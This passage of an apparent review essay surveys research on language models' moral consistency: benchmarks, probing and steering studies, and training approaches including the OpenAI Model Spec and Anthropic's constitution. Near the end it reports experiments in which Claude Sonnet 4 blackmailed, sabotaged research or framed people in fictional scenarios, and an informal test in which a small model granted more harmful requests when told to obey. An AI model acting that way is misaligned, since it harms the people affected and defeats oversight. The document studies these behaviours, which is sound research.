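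A short program like Drechsler and Plump's would not make that mistake, so a system that has to apply a fixed ranking should probably use one. But given the utility list, the same program would push the man off the footbridge and harvest the patient's organs every time. The models' choices alone do not show why they departed from that list. It may have been because something was wrong with the list, which would be the kind of resistance that Dennis and Fisher's smart home lacked. It may instead have been because the answer contained violent words, in which case the departure was luck.

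### Four conditions that need almost no moral standard

Libert and colleagues avoid asking which verdict is right. They start from the idea that a system can only conform to someone's values if it has a coherent policy, meaning that its verdicts stay the same when the morally relevant features of a case stay the same, and respond when those features change. They propose four conditions that any such policy must meet:

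| Condition | What it requires | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict stability | Rewording a case does not change how often the model chooses an action | S = 1 − √(average of v / 0.30) |
| Monotonicity | As one feature, such as the amount of harm, increases, the rate does not go back and forth | M = net change / total change |
| Decisiveness | The model nearly always makes the same choice in the same case | D = 1 − 4 × average of p(1 − p) |
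| Pareto viability | If everyone affected prefers an option and every authority permits it, the model chooses it | P = 2c − 1 |

Here p is the rate at which the model chooses the action, v is the variance of that rate across five wordings, and c is the share of correct choices in cases where everyone agrees. Before calculating S and M, Libert and colleagues correct for differences that chance alone would produce.

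If the home-care assistant always notifies the doctor under three wordings of the same refusal and never under the other two, its stability is about 0. If it notifies the doctor in 10%, 30%, 60%, 40% and 80% of runs as the risk rises, the net change is 70 points and the total change is 110, so its monotonicity is about 0.64. A notification rate of 50% gives a decisiveness of 0, and a rate of 90% gives 0.64. The overall score is the fourth root of S × M × D × P, with a negative P counted as 0, so a 0 on any one condition makes the overall score 0.

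The first three conditions compare a model's verdicts with each other. We can tell that the assistant's answer about calling the doctor should not depend on punctuation without knowing which answer is right. Libert and colleagues acknowledge that Pareto viability does contain a moral standard, but it is one that few people would reject.

Researchers also make moral judgements when they write the cases, because they have to decide which features are relevant. A programmer might read "She refused the tablet" and "She refused the tablet again" as two wordings of one case, but a nurse would see a difference.

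### Nine models in three jobs

Libert and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in three simulated jobs:

- An environmental monitor detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to intervene, but its instructions are to wait for approval.
- A support agent can recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already declined one because of the cost.
- An agent at a financial company can tell a customer what data the company collects, or follow its instructions and send a link to the privacy policy.

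Each case had five wordings and five levels of harm, price or sensitivity of the data. In some versions, extra information settled the matter, such as a manager's approval of the intervention. Each model completed 3,500 trials per job, or 10,500 in total.

No model met all four conditions in all three jobs. The average overall score ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. Rewording alone moved Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate by 99 percentage points at one level of one job, so it almost always did one thing under one wording and almost never did it under another. Eight of the nine models had at least one shift of more than 50 points. These are each model's largest shifts across 15 combinations of job and level, so the typical shift was smaller. A model with a sharp threshold might also be steady at most levels and shift only near the threshold.

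The models did respond to relevant facts. Monotonicity was at least 0.9 in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and job. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96% of the time when the extra cost was trivial and 2% of the time when it was half the customer's monthly pension.

Low decisiveness was a more common problem. In the privacy case, six of the nine models scored below 0.20, so the same prompt could easily produce opposite choices. The two highest scorers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.81) and Kimi K2.6 (0.80), had opposite policies. Claude nearly always disclosed the information, while Kimi followed its instructions in 85–90% of runs. Their similar scores are as expected, because the test does not measure which policy is right.

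A model could also be too firm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept disclosing the information after the legal team had said that the internal documents contained errors and the customer had said they would rather read the policy online.

Four models scored 0.98 or more on the chemical leak, so it seems too strong to suggest, as Libert and colleagues do, that agents based on language models are not yet the kind of thing alignment can apply to. Their result is better evidence that a model's good behaviour in one job does not reliably predict its behaviour in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 on the leak and 0.21 on the privacy question.

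A high score does not require any moral reasoning, either. The assistant that accepts every refusal because its connection to the doctor's office is broken has perfect stability, monotonicity and decisiveness. It fails only because it also accepts the refusal when everyone agrees that it should call. This makes it right in half of the settled cases and gives it a P of 0. If someone repairs the connection and adds the rule "call the doctor only when everyone agrees", the assistant scores a perfect 1 while ignoring the risk to the patient in every other case. Libert and colleagues recognise that training a model to raise its score might produce rigid rules with explicit exceptions, and offer the conditions as a minimum rather than a goal.

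### Contradictions within a single theory

The instability might arise because the models have no particular moral theory to follow. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) therefore looked for contradictions in answers to prompts that all reflect the same theory. They wrote four scenarios and, for each, three prompts in the spirit of deontology, three for utilitarianism and three for virtue ethics. Three small models answered all 36 prompts. With the help of Gemini, the researchers translated the answers into logical formulas and compared them in pairs.

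They report contradiction rates of up to 78%. The highest rate comes from one scenario under one theory, where 7 of the 9 pairs conflicted. In that scenario, someone's dying mother has dementia and keeps asking for her dead husband. Over all scenarios and theories, 19 of the 108 pairs conflicted, or about 18%.

Even the 18% is hard to interpret, because prompts for the same theory differ in more than wording. In one deontological prompt about the mother, lying to her violates a universal duty to tell the truth. In another, telling her the truth puts a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. A sensible person might answer these prompts differently, since they concern different acts and duties.

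Nokhiz and colleagues count some pairs of answers as contradictory even though both answers could be true. In the paper's main example, the right choice depends on motives and consequences according to one answer, and on weighing honesty against harm according to another. They count this as a conflict because the two conditions do not mean the same thing.

The study shows that small models emphasize whatever the prompt emphasizes. This would be a serious fault in an assistant whose users argue with it, but it is a different fault from changing a verdict when only the wording changes.

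### Sophisticated reasons for any choice

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, classified the reasons language models give in moral dilemmas using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which start with avoiding punishment and end with universal ethical principles. Thirteen models answered six well-known dilemmas, and other language models assigned each answer to a stage. About 86% of the answers fell in the top two stages. Roughly 20% of human adults reason at those stages, while most others appeal to social expectations and rules.

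The models' scores varied little with the dilemma or the style of prompt. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that the models have learned to talk like mature moral thinkers without the development that such talk normally reflects. They acknowledge that the top stages resemble the way developers train models to sound, so a high score may show little more than successful training. Two answers can both appeal to universal principles and have nothing else in common, so they go too far in treating similar scores across dilemmas as a sign that the models do not respond to the problem.

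The more troubling finding is that some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage. Overall, reasons and choices were fairly well associated, and the mismatch was largest in a few mid-sized models. No human annotators checked the scores. It is also unclear how much the mismatch matters, since Kohlberg's stages describe reasons, not choices. In his best-known dilemma, a man can steal a drug to save his dying wife, and someone could defend or condemn the theft with reasons from any stage.

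The studies by Kasat and colleagues and by Libert and colleagues are compatible because they measured different things, although one found models almost too consistent and the other found them very inconsistent. A model can explain all its answers in terms of dignity and rights and still call the doctor under one wording of a case but not under another. The facsimile problem would lead us to expect this combination.

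### Are the tests too harsh?

MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark by Chiu and colleagues, tests reasoning in more detail than most. For each of its 1,000 dilemmas, philosophers listed 10 to 30 things a good analysis should do, such as considering a particular person's interests. A language model then checks an answer against each item. Even leading models satisfied only about 60–75% of the weighted items.

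Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that this underestimates the models. An essay cannot mention everything, so they asked the models to write a list for each case, as the philosophers had. On a sample of 100 cases, Claude Opus 4.6's lists covered 89.0% of the philosophers' points, while its essays had scored 70.9%. The philosophers also missed more than twice as many points from the models' lists as the models missed from the philosophers' lists.

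They also argue that many of the philosophers' items were too specific or combined several demands, contrary to the benchmark's instructions. After they rewrote 44% of the items to be more general, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Some of this is persuasive, since a model may be aware of a consideration that its essay leaves out. But the new measures seem much worse at distinguishing between models. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose essays scored only 53.5%, covered 86.2% of the philosophers' points in its lists, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. After the rewriting, the even smaller Gemma 3 4B scored 89.0, close to GPT-5.4's 89.9. Either basic moral analysis takes very little capability, or a list of considerations is too easy to produce.

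Many of the models' extra points are also generic. Nearly half concern framing and practical wisdom, such as presenting both sides fairly or connecting the reasons to the conclusion. The philosophers added slightly more points than the models about consequences, harms and benefits. Language models were also involved at every stage, and GPT-5.4, one of the models tested, proposed the rewritten items.

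Zhu and Lazar present their paper as an answer to the sceptics, but it is compatible with most of the results above. They show that models can name the considerations that bear on a case, while Libert and colleagues show that models do not reliably reach the same decision on a case twice. Both can be true because a model may name every relevant consideration and still change its decision when the case is rephrased.

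Zhu and Lazar accept that models may do worse in messier settings, and they cite work in which irrelevant emotional details shifted verdicts by more than 30%. The main disagreement is about whether naming the right considerations counts as moral reasoning. For someone deciding whether to let an assistant call the doctor, the consistency of its decisions matters more than whether they result from moral reasoning.

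### Unstable answers inside a norm checker

These results count against relying on a language model to deliberate. If rewording a case changes the verdict, the considerations in the model's written reasoning cannot fully explain that verdict, since they were the same in both versions. People who read the reasoning to decide whether to trust the verdict may be reassured by considerations that had little effect on it.

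This gives defenders of the weak derivability claim little support if they use the same model to classify the facts. Suppose the norm base contains the rule "notify the doctor if the refusal risks serious harm", and a language model classifies the harm as serious or not. If it classifies the harm as serious in 90% of runs under one description of the case and in 10% under another, the assistant will notify the doctor at those same rates. The checker will accept every derivation, since each is valid, and the verdicts will be as unstable as the classifications. A norm base with several such terms is more vulnerable, since a change in how the model applies any one of them can change the verdict.

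None of these experiments directly measured how consistently models classify single terms, because they asked models for decisions. A narrow question such as "did she say that she understands what the tablet does?" may well get steadier answers than "what should the assistant do?". The closest evidence comes from Samway and colleagues, who used a language model to label reasons. On a sample that people had also labelled, about 15% of the model's labels were ones the people had not given, and it missed about 14% of theirs. That accuracy is adequate for comparing averages over thousands of answers, but it would be a poor basis for a decision about one patient.

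The norm checker can at least record that the call to the doctor depended on the word "serious", so people can find the unstable term and replace it with a number or a question for a nurse. A model that deliberates in prose leaves either no such record or one that may be misleading.

Under either design, repeating the question only deals with randomness. A model's temperature setting controls how random its answers are. In an insider-trading test by Libert and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3% of runs at a temperature of 0 and 53.3% at 0.6. Lowering the temperature or taking a majority vote would make the answers to one prompt more consistent, but it would not help if the model always favors calling the doctor under one wording and always opposes it under another. A system would have to reword each case several times and refer it to a person when the answers differ.

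Libert and colleagues offer two explanations for the instability. A model may have a stable policy that irrelevant wording obscures, in which case further training could bring it out. Or it may have no underlying policy, because predicting the next word always depends on the words before it. In that case, only restrictions outside the model could make its behaviour coherent. The experimental results are consistent with both explanations.

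## What has been found inside the models

A model's written reasons may only imitate moral reasoning (the facsimile problem), so some researchers study the numbers the model computes while producing its answer. If a model really reasons as a consequentialist or a deontologist, some pattern in those numbers should reflect that reasoning, and changing the pattern should change the answer.

### Reading a distinction and pushing on it

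A language model processes text in layers, each of which represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a list of numbers called activations. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, has 28 layers, each with 3,584 numbers per token. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers fit the weights to labelled examples so that the total is positive for one kind of text and negative for the other.

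Suppose a layer had only two numbers, (3, 1) after a question about rules and (1, 3) after a question about consequences. With weights of 1 and −1, the probe's totals are 2 and −2, which distinguish the two questions. The weights define a direction, (1, −1), along which the layer's numbers for the two questions differ.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may never use it. Steering tests this by changing the activations while the model runs:

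h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations, v is the direction and α is the strength of the push. Adding (1, −1) twice to (1, 3) gives (3, 1), so the later layers receive what they would have received after a question about rules. If the answer changes, the direction can affect the output. Any large enough push can change an answer, so researchers also try random directions for comparison.

Both methods assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that models represent concepts as directions of this kind. According to *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), researchers have used steering to change how truthful models are, how much they flatter users and whether they refuse requests.

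### Questions about rules and questions about outcomes

*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) applies both methods to moral questions. Of the 1,452 examples in its dataset, 1,200 pair an everyday situation from an existing collection with a templated question. Half of these questions cite a rule, such as being careful around unfamiliar animals, and ask whether an action is acceptable given that rule. The other half ask whether it is acceptable "considering the outcomes and effects on those involved". The expected answer is "acceptable" for half the questions of each type. Shi wrote another 32 questions by hand. The remaining 220 examples are legal items, which the reported results leave out.

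In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Shi found one direction that tracked the framing of the question and another that tracked the verdict. Positions along the framing direction correlated with the framing at 0.88 to 0.98 and with the verdict at no more than 0.03. In every model, positions along the two directions correlated with each other at less than 0.04 in absolute value. This counts against the idea that models place rules and prohibitions together at the strict end of a single scale. However, some of the independence comes from the study's design, because the dataset was balanced so that picking up the verdict would not have helped the framing probe predict the framing.

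Shi then steered Qwen along the framing direction and measured the change in the log odds of "acceptable" against "unacceptable". Steering one way raised the log odds by an average of 2.0 on rule-framed questions where the action was acceptable and 2.9 where it was unacceptable. An increase of 2.0 multiplies the odds by more than seven. Steering the other way lowered the log odds on outcome-framed questions by an average of 0.6 where the action was acceptable and 1.4 where it was unacceptable. Three of these four averages were larger than one standard deviation of the changes across questions. The effect was more than twice that of two random directions.

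The direction of the effect is uncertain. In Shi's main results, the push raised the figure by 2.0 on the acceptable rule-framed questions, but in a separate test of ten layers, what appears to be the same push lowered it by 1.1. Shi does not explain the discrepancy.

### Recognising the words

It would be surprising if the activations did not differ between the two framings, since the questions contain different words. Shi therefore compared the probe with methods that look only at wording:

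| Method | Templated questions | Newly worded questions |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 100% | 59.4% |
| Hand-written keyword detector | 87.9% | 75.0% |
| Statistics of single words | 100% | 50.0% |
| Statistics of word pairs | 100% | 43.8% |

On the new wordings, the probe classified 19 of the 32 questions correctly and the keyword detector classified 24. Random guessing would get at least 19 right about one time in five. The probe also failed on one of the four sources when Shi left that source out of training, with accuracy falling to 51.7%. Both framings in that source begin with the same words.

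Larger models also have this problem. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes for five kinds of moral judgement in six models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. When they reworded the scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' predictions often changed. Steering the models along the probes' directions affected whether they preferred option A or B, but did not make their moral judgements more accurate.

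Shi's best evidence that the framing direction does more than register words comes from ten pairs of questions whose correct answers are opposite under the two framings. In one pair, a doctor has a single dose of a drug for two patients, a child and a 70-year-old who was on the waiting list first. Steering raised Qwen's score on the rule-framed questions from four out of ten to seven and left its score on the outcome-framed questions at eight. Shi argues that a general push towards "acceptable" would have changed answers in both groups. But the correct answer to the doctor question is "acceptable" under the rule and "unacceptable" under the outcomes. If most pairs were like this, a general push could correct some rule-framed answers without changing outcome-framed answers where Qwen was confident in "unacceptable". Only three answers changed, which is too few to tell which explanation is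 right.

Shi claims only that models are sensitive to how a question frames morality. According to Shi, a model that distinguishes two such framings has not adopted a moral theory.

### Steering towards one theory rather than another

Xu and Sun (2026) point out in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* that Shi's study lacks a comparison with a competing framing. They built one steering vector for Kantian deontology and another for act utilitarianism in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector was the difference between a model's activations when it was told to apply the theory and when it was asked only for a decision with reasons. Another language model then scored how far each answer applied each theory, on a scale from 0 to 1.

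Telling a model in words to use one theory rather than the other changed these scores by 0.74 to 0.98, while swapping the Kantian vector for the utilitarian one changed them by a few hundredths at most. At the higher strength, the two vectors produced word-for-word identical answers in 5% to 31% of cases, depending on the model. The vectors were nearly the same because both mostly encoded a request to apply some ethical theory, and the part that distinguished them made up 5–8% of their squared length.

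The same method did separate an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one, so weak steering alone does not explain the failure. When Xu and Sun isolated the part that distinguished the theories and amplified it, they recovered between a quarter and two fifths of the effect of the written instruction. Their scores for Kantian reasoning are shaky, since a second scoring model agreed with them only weakly, but any consistent judge must give identical answers identical scores.

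Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, report much stronger control. They looked for places in a model where processing for utilitarianism and deontology shares a source and then separates, and blocked the branch for the unwanted theory. Without steering, 61% of Llama 2's classifiable answers to everyday dilemmas named utilitarianism rather than deontology. Steering could raise this to 84% or lower it to 18%. But in another model, Vicuna, steering towards utilitarianism lowered the utilitarian share from 82% to 60%.

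Yuan and colleagues classified an answer as utilitarian or deontological by which theory's name appeared in it. They chose which components to block partly by how closely the components matched the first token of that name. The method may therefore control which theory a model names more than how it reasons, although they report that a human evaluation supported it. Xu and Sun's scoring gives no credit for naming a theory without applying it, which may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies.

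### Following the reasoning step by step

A model might use several theories within one answer. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B judge 1,200 scenarios in four prescribed steps: identify the issue, consider intentions and context, look at the situation from several perspectives, and reach a judgement. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, then divided 100 points for each step among five theories:

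- Kantian deontology
- act utilitarianism
- virtue ethics
- contractualism (justifiability to each person affected)
- contractarianism, which grounds morality in rules that self-interested people would agree to

The theory with the most points at each step counts as dominant. The dominant theory changed in 55.4–57.7% of transitions between steps and stayed the same throughout in 16.4–17.8% of answers. If it were chosen at random at each step from three equally likely theories, these figures would be about 67% and 4%, so it persists somewhat more than chance would predict.

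The switches may reflect only small changes in reasoning, because the dominant theory typically gets only about 35 of the 100 points. If an answer about the refused tablet gets 36 points for deontology and 34 for utilitarianism at one step, and the reverse at the next, this counts as a complete switch, although the reasoning has barely changed. The instruction also differs at each step. All three models shifted towards utilitarianism at the step about several perspectives, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction may have encouraged this.

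The labels are hard to check. Human annotators' point splits had an average cosine similarity of 0.859 with the scoring model's, where 1 means the same proportions. But a rater who gave every theory 20 points without reading the answer would score 0.89 against a split of 35, 25, 20, 15 and 5. Human annotators also considered 94.4% of the switches they saw logically justified, whereas the scoring model rated almost none of them justified. Its average rating was about 0.19 out of 1, and nearly all of that came from answers with no switches, which automatically got a 1.

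Huang and colleagues next trained probes to recover the point splits from the activations at the end of each step. The best probes had 22.2% lower error for Llama and 16.8% lower error for Qwen than always predicting the average split for that step, on the standard measure of error between two distributions. At the last step, they identified the dominant theory 63% of the time for Llama and 67% for Qwen. However, by the end of a step the model has already written the text that the scoring model labelled, so the probes may recover what the text is about rather than what led the model to write it.

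A separate experiment suggests that a single theory may be a poor guide. Six OpenAI models matched the expected answer in 60.8% of cases when they reasoned in steps and could mix theories, but in 53.4% when they had to use one theory throughout. But Llama and Qwen were harder to persuade when their answers had kept to one theory. They changed or modified their judgement in 68.3% of attempts to persuade them after such answers, compared with 88.3% after answers that switched theories. This comparison covers only 40 answers, and the single-theory answers may have come from easier cases.

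### What would make a model a consequentialist

Calling a model a consequentialist or deontological reasoner would require evidence that something inside it works as the theory does. The distinction between the two kinds of reasoning would have to survive rewording and operate even when nobody mentions rules or outcomes. Shi tested the second requirement by giving a model neutral prompts, and found no link between its position on the framing direction and the kind of reasoning it then used (a correlation of −0.056).

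Steering would have to change verdicts where the theories disagree. For example, raising the benefit of the refused tablet should eventually make a consequentialist assistant willing to lie about it, but should affect a deontological one little. Steering from one theory to the other should change this pattern, not just make the assistant say "acceptable" more often or mention duties. Xu and Sun's comparison would help, though they measured the reasons in an answer and not its verdict.

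If models rely on the distinction, removing it should also weaken the behaviour. But when Shi removed both directions from the activations, the verdicts hardly changed. The directions may still matter, since models may store the same information in several places, but it is unclear whether models normally use them.

Even a model that passed all these tests might be a consequentialist only about some questions, since the reasons models give depend heavily on the case. Similar tests could also show whether a model works like a norm checker, though none of these studies looked for this. The model's activations would have to record whether each condition of a rule holds, and changing one of those conditions should change the verdict.

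### From small models to the largest

Outsiders need a model's weights to probe or steer it, which is why Huang and colleagues could study only GPT-5's outputs. The steering studies by Shi, by Yuan and colleagues, and by Xu and Sun all used models with 6 to 9 billion parameters. Shi also steered the model at the end of the prompt and measured a one-word verdict. A model that reasons at length before answering might correct for the steering or amplify its effect.

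Some internal patterns seem to depend on model size. Xu and colleagues found that probe accuracy levelled off by layer 20 in their smaller models but kept improving until about layer 60 in Llama-3.3-70B. Other patterns hardly changed with size. In the Qwen family, the 72-billion-parameter model separated virtue ethics from the other theories in almost the same way as the 7-billion-parameter one.

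Models of similar size can also differ greatly. Huang and colleagues' probes worked best about 78% of the way through Llama-3.3-70B but only 21% of the way through Qwen2.5-72B. Before steering, answers that kept to one theory were slightly more accurate than the rest in both models. Steering widened this advantage in Qwen, from 2.8 to 4.0 percentage points, but removed it in Llama. The steered models ran at lower numerical precision than the unsteered ones, which may have affected the comparison. If two open models of about 70 billion parameters can respond to steering in opposite ways, results from either are weak evidence about a much larger model that outsiders cannot examine.

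## Training on theories, rules and reasons, and what developers do

Companies that own the largest models can train them in different ways and compare the results, although outsiders cannot look inside these models. Academic researchers do the same with small open models. If reasons matter, a model whose training includes them should behave better than one trained only on correct answers. The difference should show mainly in generalisation, which is success in situations unlike the training examples, because in familiar situations a model can repeat what it has memorised.

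### Rewarding a model for following a theory

An and Du (2025), in *MoralReason*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to decide as a utilitarian, a deontologist or a virtue ethicist would. They took 680 dilemmas from an existing collection, each with two possible actions on which human annotators had disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4, another language model, reasoned through every dilemma under each theory and picked an action, which became the label for that theory. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier will soon be able to fight again. The label is to kill him under utilitarianism and to spare him under the other two theories.

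An and Du kept the 171 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed, and used 119 for training and 50 for testing. During training, the model wrote four answers to a dilemma, and the procedure pushed it towards those that scored above the group's average. Each answer's score had two parts:

- The choice earned 3 points if it matched the theory's label, −1 if it did not and −3 if it was unclear.
- Each word from a list associated with the theory earned 0.3 points, up to a maximum of 2.

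An answer that makes the wrong choice gets at most 1 point, however many of the listed words it uses, so it cannot outscore one that makes the labelled choice. But when all four answers make the labelled choice, their scores differ only because of their vocabulary. An answer with seven listed words then gets the full bonus, even though a careful argument in other words gets no bonus. This part of the reward trains the model to sound like a Kantian or a utilitarian, which is close to what Kasat and colleagues call moral ventriloquism.

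The test prompts did not mention any theory. An and Du calculated s, the share of a theory's labelled actions that the model chose, and converted the shares for the three theories into scores that add up to 1:

score for theory f = exp(s_f / τ) / [exp(s₁ / τ) + exp(s₂ / τ) + exp(s₃ / τ)]

The constant τ controls how much the formula magnifies differences between the shares.

| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue score |
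|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| Trained towards utilitarianism | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| Trained towards deontology | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

The two trained models clearly changed, but a score of 0.964 does not mean that the model made the utilitarian choice 96% of the time. If τ were 0.1, the original model's scores of 0.586 and 0.207 would reflect a gap of only about ten percentage points between the underlying shares.

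An and Du report the best score that each model reached during training, measured on the test dilemmas. The deontological model peaked halfway through training and then got worse, so its reported score of 0.657 is probably too high. Training towards virtue ethics only lowered the virtue score. An and Du suggest that the model already leaned towards virtue ethics, but its starting score of 0.586 left plenty of room for improvement.

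The model carried a pattern of choices over to 50 dilemmas it had not seen, although these came from the same collection and had the same format. It is unclear whether the reasoning helped, because An and Du compare the trained models only with the original model, not with one rewarded for its choices alone. The labels also reflect Claude's idea of what each theory requires.

Kasat and colleagues' comparison of 13 models is also inconclusive. Models with extra training in reasoning did not give significantly more mature-sounding reasons than the others (p = 0.065), but the largest models with this training had the smallest mismatch between their reasons and their choices.

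### Moral rewards in repeated games

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, built the moral criterion into the reward. They trained Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter model, on a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 4 and the other gets nothing. The prompt called the choices "action1" and "action2" so that the model could not rely on text about the game in its earlier training data. The model replied with only the name of an action and no written reasoning. In the main experiments, its opponent was a program that copied the model's previous move.

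| Training | Reward for each move | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own points | To defect |
| Deontological | −3 for defecting against a player who has just cooperated, otherwise 0 | Almost never to break this norm |
| Utilitarian | Both players' points added together | To cooperate |
| Selfish and deontological | Its own points, with the same penalty of 3 | To defect about half the time, but not against a cooperator |

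Tennant and colleagues also trained some models to act selfishly for 500 episodes and then morally for another 500. In later tests, these models behaved much like models given only moral training, so the moral training had largely undone the selfish training.

Tennant and colleagues tested whether the training generalised by having the models play four other games, with different points and new names for the actions, against an opponent that moved at random. They measured "moral regret", which is how far a model's moral reward fell short of the highest available. The deontological model's moral regret was very low in every game. The utilitarian model cooperated almost regardless of the game, even in one where defecting would have produced more points in total.

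The model could not have learned otherwise from the original game, because cooperating there adds 2 points to the total whatever the opponent does. A model that always cooperates therefore scores the same as one that works out the best total. Abramowitz and Mattei's point about outcomes applies here, since the rewards fitted both standards and the model apparently learned the simpler one. It also did as well as the deontological model on the deontological test, because a model that always cooperates never defects against a cooperator.

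The two models did not face equally hard tests, so this result does not necessarily favour rules over calculation. The deontological norm depends only on the opponent's last move and requires the same behaviour in every game, while a utilitarian player has to read a new table of points each time.

The models also may not have learned anything moral. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2", the models could not adjust properly. They also tended to repeat their usual pattern in unrelated prompts that used the same two names but contained no points. Tennant and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent with the learned values, but a habit tied to the names would produce the same pattern.

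*Pedagogical Games* (2026) reports wider transfer. Training on purely numerical games, with no moral language, reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated interactive settings. This happened only after training on public goods games, where each member's contribution benefits the whole group, and not after two-player reciprocity games. The difficulty of the games also had to suit the model. A moral reward can therefore work without giving the model reasons, but its effect seems to depend a good deal on which game the researchers choose.

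Training on example answers can also make a model's actions inconsistent with its stated beliefs. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes versions of GPT-4o trained on examples from a "rational" or a "moral" formula for valuing outcomes in economic games. The moral version always proposed an equal split when dividing money. But both versions sometimes stated beliefs about the other player that did not fit their choices.

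In an informal test, a small Llama model that was told it was not in training granted 2 of 20 harmful requests. It granted 14 when the prompt added that duty required it to obey its developer, and 9 when the prompt also ruled out appeals to consequences. The test's author took the increase as a sign of less deception, but it may show only that a model obeys more when told to, since the test used one model and 20 questions and equated duty with obedience.

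### OpenAI's written rules

A one-line reward is not enough for a general-purpose assistant. In *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, Tennant accepts that predefined moral rewards are too simple and inflexible to adapt to different users, and proposes combining them with rewards learned from people. Large AI companies instead write long documents about how their models should behave and use these in training.

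OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company's Model Spec gives every policy and instruction a level of authority, and that when two conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. A few hard rules bind everyone, so no user or developer can authorise the model to help make a bomb. Most policies are defaults that developers or users can change. For example, the model should generally agree to insult a user who asks for it, because the request has more authority than the default against abuse.

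This ranking of instructions looks much like the ranked norms of a norm checker, except that an instruction's rank depends on who gave it, not on how much is at stake. OpenAI wants its models to respect this order even when some people would disagree with the result. It says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one the models should pursue autonomously. This approach is close to the weak derivability claim, since people make the main moral choices beforehand. Contrary to the strong claim, OpenAI also doubts that a more intelligent model could do without such a document, because intelligence alone does not settle which values should take priority.

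The Model Spec still leaves the model much to weigh. The model should follow the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter, and for grey areas the Spec lists considerations to balance. For example, a model whose actions have side effects should prefer reversible and proportionate steps and avoid unpleasant surprises, but also finish the task efficiently. A home-care assistant deciding whether to call the doctor would have to weigh several of these considerations against each other. OpenAI does not expect explicit rules ever to cover everything that matters.

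OpenAI teaches models its specifications through deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall the relevant text and reason from it before answering. Suppose the text required the assistant to notify the doctor "if a refusal risks serious harm". The model would recall this sentence, write that the patient's refusal does risk serious harm, and conclude that it must notify the doctor. This is close to a derivability check in prose, but no proof checker inspects the steps, the model itself decides what counts as serious, and its written reasoning may not reflect what determined the answer.

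OpenAI says that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. It reports that deliberative alignment helps with this but is not a complete solution. In March 2026 it released a set of tests covering the Model Spec, with results showing that its newer models comply more than its older ones. It adds that the comparison slightly favours newer models, because the tests measure older ones against policies written later. Other things also changed between models, so the results don't measure how much deliberative alignment contributed.

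### Anthropic's constitution and training on reasons

In *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic relies more on explaining its reasons to its models and on their judgement, although it keeps some fixed prohibitions. It thinks these explanations make good values more likely to develop in training, and warns that the models may not always live up to the document.

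The two companies differ mainly in emphasis. OpenAI's models also have considerations to weigh, and Anthropic's also have rules that they may not reconsider. No deployed system only deliberates or only applies rules, so comparing the companies' products would not show which approach works better. An experiment that varies only the training examples is more useful.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) ran experiments of this kind at Anthropic. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. They then trained copies of the model on different sets of examples and averaged the rate of misconduct over the three situations.

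| Added training examples | Size (tokens) | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar situations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| An AI advises users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | About 3 million | 19% |

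Training the model on thousands of examples of good behaviour had little effect, even though the examples closely resembled the test. Adding the reasons for that behaviour had a much larger effect. In the advice examples, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it, yet training on them improved the model's behaviour when it had to act for itself. These results fit Millière's criticism of training on safe responses to particular prompts.

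For the advice in the last row, a model wrote a first answer under instructions to follow the constitution, then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution provided. Both versions were meant to be thoughtful advice, but only the rewritten one helped much. So including reasons in the examples is not enough; what the reasons say seems to matter too. But rewriting could also have improved the answers in other ways, and Kutasov and colleagues did not test examples that paired good actions with equally careful but irrelevant reasons.

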